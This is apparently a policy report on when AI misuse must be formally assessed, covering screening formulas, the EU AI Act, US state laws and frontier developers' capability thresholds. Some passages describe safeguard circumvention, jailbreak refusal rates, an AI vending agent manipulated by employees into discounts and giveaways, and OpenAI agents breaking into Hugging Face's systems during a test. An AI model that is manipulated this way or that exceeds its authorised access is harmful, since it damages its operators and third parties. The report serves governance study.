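| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | Foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three serious effects | Included in "misuse" | Included in "misuse", but not named |
| Australia, threshold assessment | Any of eight risks is medium or high | Named, as "malicious use" | Included in "misuse" and "other deviations from expected use" |
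| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A higher share of 169 points, in four levels | One yes-or-no question | No specific risk question |
| UK, toolkit | A risk exceeds the organisation's own appetite | Cyber-attacks and data poisoning come under security | Not a risk category, though past user errors can inform likelihood |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether the system could be "at heightened risk of being an exploitation target for malicious actors", with fraud as the example. None of the risk questions there covers staff who rely on the system too much, so the score does not rise if a benefits officer stops reading the files because the recommendations are usually right.

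In any of these screenings, organisations could also ask who might overestimate what the system does, and what that person would do next. This would add perhaps ten minutes to the time needed to fill in a form.

### Where to put the cut-off

A formal assessment takes money and staff time, and it can delay a product that people need. It is worth doing when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than that cost:

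remaining harm per year × years × chance that the assessment leads to a change × share of the harm that the change prevents > cost of the assessment

It is easy to overlook the chance that an assessment will change the project. If the team would release the same product whatever the assessors found, the assessment prevents no harm, however dangerous the product is. In 41% of survey responses from the Australian trial, respondents reported that the assessment had led to changes in the project. But the Digital Transformation Agency did not measure whether those changes prevented any harm, and most of the projects were low-risk.

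An organisation can't do this calculation properly for every system, because estimating the harm well is a large part of the assessment. But it can do the calculation for a few typical systems and use the results to set its list, score or rating.

Severe and irreversible harms deserve more weight than the formula gives them. If a shop's AI assistant refuses refunds it should have paid, the shop can learn of the error from complaints and repay the customers, so monitoring the assistant after release is an easy substitute for assessing it beforehand. Monitoring is not enough when the first sign of trouble is a death. The Canadian questionnaire partly accounts for this, with questions on whether a decision's effects are reversible and how long they last.

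Screening should also give extra weight to uncertainty. A team that estimates harm at $50,000 a year can be overestimating by at most $50,000, but the true figure could be $500,000. The less a team knows, the more the risk of a large underestimate matters, and the more the team might learn from an assessment. This reasoning is behind Australia's rule of choosing the higher rating, and it is an argument against Canada's rule of choosing the lowest score.

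### The voice service at the cut-off

After its redesign, the company that rebuilds patients' voices still expects $48,000 of harm a year, $18,000 from fraud and $30,000 from honest mistakes. All numbers here are illustrative. A formal assessment would cost $15,000, and the company thinks there is a 30% chance it would lead to a change that halves the harm. On average, the assessment would save 0.3 × 0.5 × $48,000 = $7,200 a year.

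Over one year, the assessment costs about twice what it saves. Over three years it saves $21,600 and is worth doing. Even if the company leaves out the 60% of fraud that would happen anyway through other tools, the three-year saving is $16,740, still slightly more than the cost. Whether the assessment is worth doing depends on how long the assessors' findings stay useful, so if the company plans to rebuild the product next year, it shouldn't count three years of savings.

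It also depends on the fraud estimate, which the company knows could be ten times too high or too low.

| Attempted fraud | Remaining harm a year | Average saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | $31,800 | $4,770 |
| As estimated | $48,000 | $7,200 |
| Ten times the estimate | $210,000 | $31,500 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the average saving is $14,490 a year, and the assessment almost pays for itself in the first year. The company's best guess is the same as before, but accounting for its uncertainty doubles the value of the assessment.

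A screening list that named health uses or vulnerable users would have required the assessment at once, without this arithmetic. The one-year calculation gives a different result mainly because the $48,000 leaves out some harms. The $300 average for honest mistakes obscures cases where a carer's call leads to a procedure the patient did not want. People put health on such lists because cases like that are rare, severe and hard to price.

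However, the list is crude. It would also require a formal assessment of an app that reminds the same patients to charge their tablets, where the calculation would correctly weigh against one. When the list and the calculation give different results, the company should find out which harm accounts for the difference. Here it is the unwanted procedure, which nobody can undo, so the company should probably pay the $15,000 and have the assessors start with carers' calls to clinics.

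## When does the law require an assessment of misuse?

The law requires a formal assessment for some systems, whatever the organisation's own screening shows. Legislators usually base this requirement on facts that are relatively easy to check, such as the purpose the provider sells the system for, how much computing went into training the model, what personal data the system handles, or what kind of decision it affects. They rarely base it on the potential for misuse, presumably because that is hard to measure and companies would dispute it.

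The EU AI Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse can apply in ways that look odd. Suppose one company sells software that clones narrators' voices for audiobooks, and another sells software that ranks job applicants. Fraudsters would find the voice software much more useful. But the duty will apply only to the ranking software, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not audiobooks.

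### High-risk systems in the EU

According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, a system can be high-risk in either of two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety check under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. The overview gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring as examples.

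A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

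Both routes start from the system's purpose. The potential for misuse matters only after a system qualifies as high-risk, when Article 9 of the Act applies. *Article 9*, the European Commission's official online text, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks of intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, add any risks found after release, and take measures against them.

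A provider must evaluate the risks of misuse and probably must also reduce them. One paragraph ties the measures to the risks of intended use, so a provider could argue that it need not act on misuse. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include the risks of misuse, and requires the residual risk to be acceptable.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. For example, a provider of exam-marking software can stop teachers from releasing marks that nobody has checked, but can do little about a head teacher who copies the marks into a spreadsheet and uses them to decide which teachers to dismiss.

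Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, encourages providers to give a system extra training against foreseeable misuse but does not require it. The lack of a requirement may matter little for a CV sorter with fixed functions, but it matters more for a system built on a language model, because training is one of the main ways to change how such a system responds to harmful requests. A provider that declines to retrain must still reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level by other means.

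Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed an early draft of the law and described Article 9 as a backup for risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. He recommended that organisations voluntarily include lower-risk systems in their risk management, partly because most of its cost is fixed. That is good advice for a large company that already has a high-risk product. But if the audiobook company has only one product, it would pay the whole fixed cost for a system that the law does not require it to assess.

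### Systems sold for every purpose

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 blur the distinction between intended purpose and misuse. Under them, a provider that markets a system broadly and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses counts as intending those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Foreseeability would therefore help decide whether a system is high-risk.

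If a provider advertises a general assistant for "any office task", which would include ranking job applicants, the draft would require the provider to either treat the assistant as high-risk or exclude such uses in all its materials. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends this principle to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting recruitment into several steps that each look harmless.

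Most providers will probably choose exclusion, which can leave customers without their help. Suppose a supermarket chain turns the assistant into a hiring tool and so takes on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documents, describe known failings and give technical access. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, removes this obligation if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The supermarket would then have to assess the misuse of a system it did not build and may be unable to inspect.

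The guidelines are still a draft, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Comments are open until 23 July 2026, and formal adoption will follow. In *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timetable for adoption, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

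### Later dates and older systems

Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law. So as of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet require anyone to assess misuse.

The legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared in its final form, and the European standard on AI risk management was still a draft.

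Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without an Article 9 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers update AI products often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives them a reason to delay a redesign that would make misuse harder.

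### A ban that depends on safeguards

One new rule comes much closer to making misuse a trigger. In May 2026 the Commission reviewed the Act's lists of banned and high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission saw no immediate need to change the high-risk list but identified a possible gap concerning AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Legislators responded with a ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

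The ban obviously covers a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also covers a system with an innocent purpose if three things are true:

- the prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works;
- a user can produce it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

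A photo editor sold for holiday pictures could meet all three conditions. The provider has no explicit duty to write a misuse assessment, but it needs something very similar to know whether it is allowed to sell the product.

The European Union also counts getting round the safeguards as foreseeable misuse, provided this takes no significant technical modification. The provider must therefore consider users who disguise a request with innocent wording, but may not have to consider someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. This distinction will be hard to draw, because retraining can take few resources, as the research on protein models showed.

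The law treats accidental misuse differently for deployers and providers. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so an employee who produces it by accident does not breach the ban. A provider's safeguards must prevent the output whatever the user intended.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have no single purpose, so legislators could not easily regulate them by purpose. They regulated the most powerful ones by capability instead. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not qualify.

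Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from its development, release or use. "Use" is not limited to the intended purpose, so a provider that sells its model for writing and programming must still consider whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The Act's recitals name intentional misuse as a source of systemic risk, and their examples include lower barriers to making weapons and stronger hacking abilities.

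According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, the duty applies to providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model does not normally have this duty.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Code, they must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Misuse is a central concern in the first three. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show by other means that any model above the threshold that it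 sells complies.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance either. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Parts of the Code also need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which came out more than a year after the Code, deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

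These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In Europe, developers of frontier models must therefore already assess misuse, but makers of CV-sorting tools have another year before they must do so.

The weakness of this approach is that it covers accidental misuse only when the harm is very large. If a million people trust a chatbot's medical advice too much, the effect on public health might count as a systemic risk, but the same mistake by a few hundred patients of one clinic almost certainly wouldn't.

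A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates them, they must assess systemic risks from their services, including deliberate manipulation. If one of these platforms or search engines contains an AI system, the authorities that enforce the AI Act start from that assessment.

### Personal data and effects on people

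The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An assessment is always required in three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

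The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is often the deployer. For example, a charity that offers a chatbot to thousands of people with depression would have to assess the risks to them, including the risk that staff read conversations they have no reason to see. The risk that a model could help a criminal write malicious software might not alone require such an assessment, because it doesn't come from the use of personal data. For many ordinary AI products, though, the GDPR is currently the only law that requires a formal assessment.

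The AI Act will add a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers. This duty was also postponed, to 2 December 2027 for most of the systems it covers. Deployers will be able to reuse the relevant parts of a data-protection assessment, but they should do so carefully, because Article 27 requires them to describe how they will use the system in line with its intended purpose. A council that only fills in the required headings could easily overlook the possibility that an official will rely on the system for something else.

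### The United States

No general federal law requires private companies to assess the misuse of AI, but several states have acted.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model.

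This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The same attack seems to fall outside that part of the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, which is a strange gap. Almost all accidental misuse falls outside that part too.

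The law also makes some allowance for harm that people could have caused without the model. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not an AI foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model on the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information.

Amendments agreed when the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 made it closely follow California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

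Colorado's 2024 AI law defined its scope by the effect on people, covering systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It would have required deployers to complete impact assessments focused on discrimination. Legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before that date with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review, without the general duty to complete an impact assessment.

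M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put this and other minimum practices in place. They can grant waivers, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The requirement again depends on how the output is used, not on whether the system could be misused. An assistant that only drafts emails would not normally need an assessment, even if officials started pasting confidential files into it.

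In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, but a court or Congress could override them.

### The dispute over what is foreseeable

Even where the law clearly requires a provider to assess foreseeable misuse, lawyers can disagree about how much the assessment must cover. They disagree most about general-purpose systems and agents, which people can use in an almost unlimited number of ways.

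A provider's best argument for limiting its assessment is that the Act covers only "reasonably" foreseeable misuse. According to the online copy of *Recital 65* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, such misuse results from "readily predictable human behaviour" given a system's characteristics and use. The provider can argue that someone who spends three weeks finding a way past a chatbot's safeguards is not behaving in a readily predictable way, and that if every conceivable misuse counted, "reasonably" would mean nothing and the assessment could never be finished. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also supports some limit, because it finds that the principle of proportionality shapes the Act's controls alongside precaution.

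The opposing argument is that a provider has to foresee the kind of misuse but not its details. The Maryland court that ruled against the cologne maker Faberge did not expect it to predict that a girl would try to scent a candle with cologne. The provider of an online chatbot is much better placed than Faberge to foresee misuse, because it may be able to see what people ask for. Once a thousand users have tried to get the same harmful answer, the provider can predict that others will try too. Article 9 supports this argument by requiring providers to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after release.

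Either side could cite the new ban on sexual imagery. Its recital expressly treats circumventing safeguards as a form of foreseeable misuse. A provider could argue that legislators would not have needed to mention circumvention if the ordinary meaning already included it, but this argument is weak because the recital uses the word "including" to introduce circumvention as an example of foreseeable misuse, not an addition to it.

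AI agents make it harder to decide when the law requires an assessment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. Employees persuaded Claude to give steep discounts, and it did not detect that they were exploiting its prices. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

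It was entirely foreseeable that people would try to get free goods from a machine that could set its own prices, though nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee the fish. An agent can behave in countless ways, but it usually has permission to do only a few things. A provider can list those permissions (making payments, sending messages, deleting files) and ask who might abuse each one, or grant it without realising what the agent could do. The provider can argue more strongly that a misuse was unforeseeable when a deployer later connected the agent to tools the provider never knew about.

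Even so, the vending agent would probably not be high-risk, because the Act does not list running a snack machine as a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code of Practice requires the companies that provide the most powerful models to take extensive measures to prevent it. Those companies may not know what an agent built on their model can spend or delete.

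The draft guidelines have opened a related dispute about whether a system can be classified by a foreseeable use that its provider neither mentions nor rules out. Providers can point out that the Act defines intended purpose by what their documents specify, so a use they don't mention isn't part of it. The Commission also accepts in the draft that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, which makes it awkward to count a foreseeable but unmentioned use as intended. The Commission's best answer is that a company advertising a system for everything has specified every use. That is convincing for an assistant sold for "any office task", but less so for a system whose provider describes its functions modestly and forgets to rule out hiring.

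The broader view of foreseeability seems right for general kinds of misuse. It would require providers to anticipate such misuse, as makers of cologne and ladders have long had to, and Article 9 already excuses them from risks they cannot reasonably reduce. The courts are unlikely to settle the point soon, since the article does not apply until December 2027.

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

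| Law | Trigger | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Intended purpose | Provider evaluates and reduces risks, including from foreseeable misuse | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products in Annex I | Intended purpose and product-safety law | Broadly the same, though some products follow their own sector's rules | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on abusive sexual imagery | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Provider must not sell the system; in practice it has to assess misuse to know | Since 2 December 2026 |
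| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Provider assesses and reduces systemic risks, including from misuse | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designation, at 45 million or more monthly EU users | Platform assesses systemic risks, including manipulation of its service | In force |
| GDPR | Use of personal data likely to create a high risk to people | Data-protection impact assessment | Since 25 May 2018 |
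| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training calculations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Published framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Automated systems that influence important decisions about people | Notices, explanations and human review; no general impact assessment | From 1 January 2027 |
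| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Significant effect on rights or safety | Impact assessment before use | Deadline was 3 April 2026 |

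## When do developers of the most capable models treat misuse potential as significant?

Screening by purpose works for a CV sorter because its provider can say what it is for. A general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, including writing a wedding speech, checking a tax return and explaining how viruses spread, so its purpose doesn't show whether it needs a formal assessment. Requiring one for every such model would include small models that couldn't help anybody do serious damage, while exempting them all would leave the most dangerous models without a formal assessment.

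Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and test each new model for them. If a model has such an ability, or may have it, the developer has committed to a fuller assessment and stronger safeguards. The level of ability that triggers this commitment is called a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation organisation METR in which nine of twelve published company policies had such thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

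### What four companies have committed to

The table paraphrases the misuse thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Microsoft.

| Company and date of policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known types of weapon; at a higher level, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
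| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats. "Critical": helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or doing all the technical work without a person | "High": removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. "Critical": attacking well-protected systems with little or no human guidance | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
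| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A company governance body |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Significant help to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon | Significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Senior executives or their delegates |

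The companies largely agree on the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns models that help amateurs make known weapons. Two of the companies compare a model's help with a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, uses the best AI models of 2023.

The policies differ more in what triggers the fuller assessment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the threshold, so that it can plan a response in time. Microsoft first tests for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and advanced programming. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, which rates its dangerous abilities from low to critical. A high or critical rating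 leads to further review and safeguards.

Anthropic now assesses the risks of its models mainly on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, whether or not they have crossed a threshold. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The thresholds mostly determine which safeguards the company plans to have. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report. The version of the policy in force since 8 July was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

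Tests often can't rule out a dangerous ability, and when they can't, companies have usually treated the model as if it had that ability. Anthropic did this for biological and chemical weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year, while noting that it had no definitive evidence. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks, because scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

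This caution is sensible when a test takes months and a mistake could be catastrophic. But once a company treats every new model as over the threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and the important question becomes whether the safeguards work.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a model reaching a misuse threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

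On 1 September OpenAI went further and designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

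Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, a model is Critical if it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published examples cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, so applying the word "many" depends on OpenAI's judgement, which was cautious here, or on results it hasn't described.

The designation contributed to a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Astra was only part of the reason for these measures, since OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test.

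OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate classifiers and monitoring have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

It is hard to say whether that is enough, because OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and decides for itself what is sufficient. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised this objection in 2025. It also called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and pointed out that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. But it considered misuse of models that stay on the developer's computers relatively low-stakes,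 since people would probably notice small misuses before large ones and the developer could withdraw the model.

### Setting thresholds by expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies, so that no company gains by choosing a weaker one. For misuse, they would base the threshold on expected harm. In their most detailed example, cybercrime, they estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success.

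They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from mass phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) to sabotage of national infrastructure. Then they estimate how much attackers would add to this cost if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the strong hacking model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026.

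The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that the model would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones would succeed, which adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies assumes 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per successful attack, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

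The ten types together add $67.9 billion a year. The researchers then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with filters on dangerous requests | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
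| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below it, a developer would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. Anterola and colleagues call this a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguard achieves it.

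They acknowledge that most of the inputs are guesses. They chose the number of attacks of each type so that the harms would add up to $500 billion, and they had no measurements to support the adjustments for different kinds of release. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assumed, the harm from even the release to vetted customers would exceed $1 billion. Using another method, they put the success rate for the attack on a company network at 8.4% instead of 60%. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

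Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from defenders using AI, which makes their total too high. If defenders cancelled out half of the added harm from the less skilled types of attack, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. But the calculation covers only extra attacks, which makes the total too low, because existing criminals would presumably use the model too. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that alone would add $16 billion.

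A more basic problem is that the total barely depends on the ability the researchers measured. Their total for a model that never completes the attack on the company network is still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the benchmark. By that standard, much weaker models were already far over the $1 billion limit, so developers can't use it to tell when a new model has become dangerous.

The proposed minimum threshold therefore doesn't use the dollar figure. A model would cross it by completing the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time, with a fixed amount of computing. So although the proposal is to define thresholds by expected harm, it uses a capability test, at least for now.

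The method does not yet produce a numerical estimate for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against real cases, and no available test covers every step from planning to release. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts first need to estimate how much AI helps at the hardest practical stages, such as obtaining materials.

### Which makes the better test?

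The main advantage of a capability test is that a developer can run it before release and an outsider can repeat it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten in an evaluation reported in April 2026, and in six of ten in a later one. Anyone with access to both models and the simulated network could rerun the test and compare their success rates.

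Even so, the result depends on how testers run the test. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' progress through the attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget because a developer could otherwise stay under a threshold by testing with fewer tokens. Ten attempts are also very few, since a model that succeeds once in every 20 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all ten. The researchers want a statistical lower bound to prevent one lucky run from crossing the threshold, but one lucky run would still cross it because the bound they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once.

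Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure harm, because harm also depends on who can use the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The same model can be acceptable for vetted security staff but unacceptable as a free download. Expected harm, which is what people ultimately care about, accounts for both factors and lets a company compare a stricter safeguard with a narrower release in the same units. But a company under pressure to release could get the answer it wanted by changing one uncertain assumption, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

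Defining a threshold in terms of harm does not help much by itself. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to added expected harm "at severe scale" but give no number, so an outsider can't easily tell when a model has crossed one.

For now, capability tests seem the better trigger for a fuller assessment, because a trigger has to be quick and hard to dispute. Expected harm seems the better guide to what happens next, when assessors have more time and can give a range of estimates and explain which assumptions matter most. Anterola and colleagues come close to this view, describing their harm model as a way to inform thresholds and leaving release decisions to a wider review.

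### Should companies be able to move their own thresholds?

Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows why critics worry. Until May 2026, a model crossed it if it significantly helped attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make or obtain weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it admitted that "many models already" gave such help on a literal reading of the threshold. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. It revised the wording in May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new threshold is much higher because it requires a model to replace scarce world-leading specialists rather than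 just give significant help.

The new wording may well be better, because "significant help" could describe what a good search engine provides, and a threshold that every model crosses is useless as a warning. But an outsider can't tell whether a company is correcting a badly written rule or relaxing one it was about to break, because the company would give the same explanation in either case.

Anthropic defends flexibility partly on practical grounds. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the delay had produced better tests. It extended the interval to six months. It now argues that nobody can specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous, so a developer should have to make a strong overall case for safety instead.

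Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some commitments apply whatever competitors do, including filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures for models that cross the weapons thresholds.

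Anthropic's record on cyberattacks is probably the best evidence for its position. It had listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch but never set a threshold. In February 2026 it dropped the category, yet two months later it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI, which had a threshold, released the weaker GPT-5.5 that month with extra safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirmed that its general models block most cybersecurity work, with fuller access for vetted professionals. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

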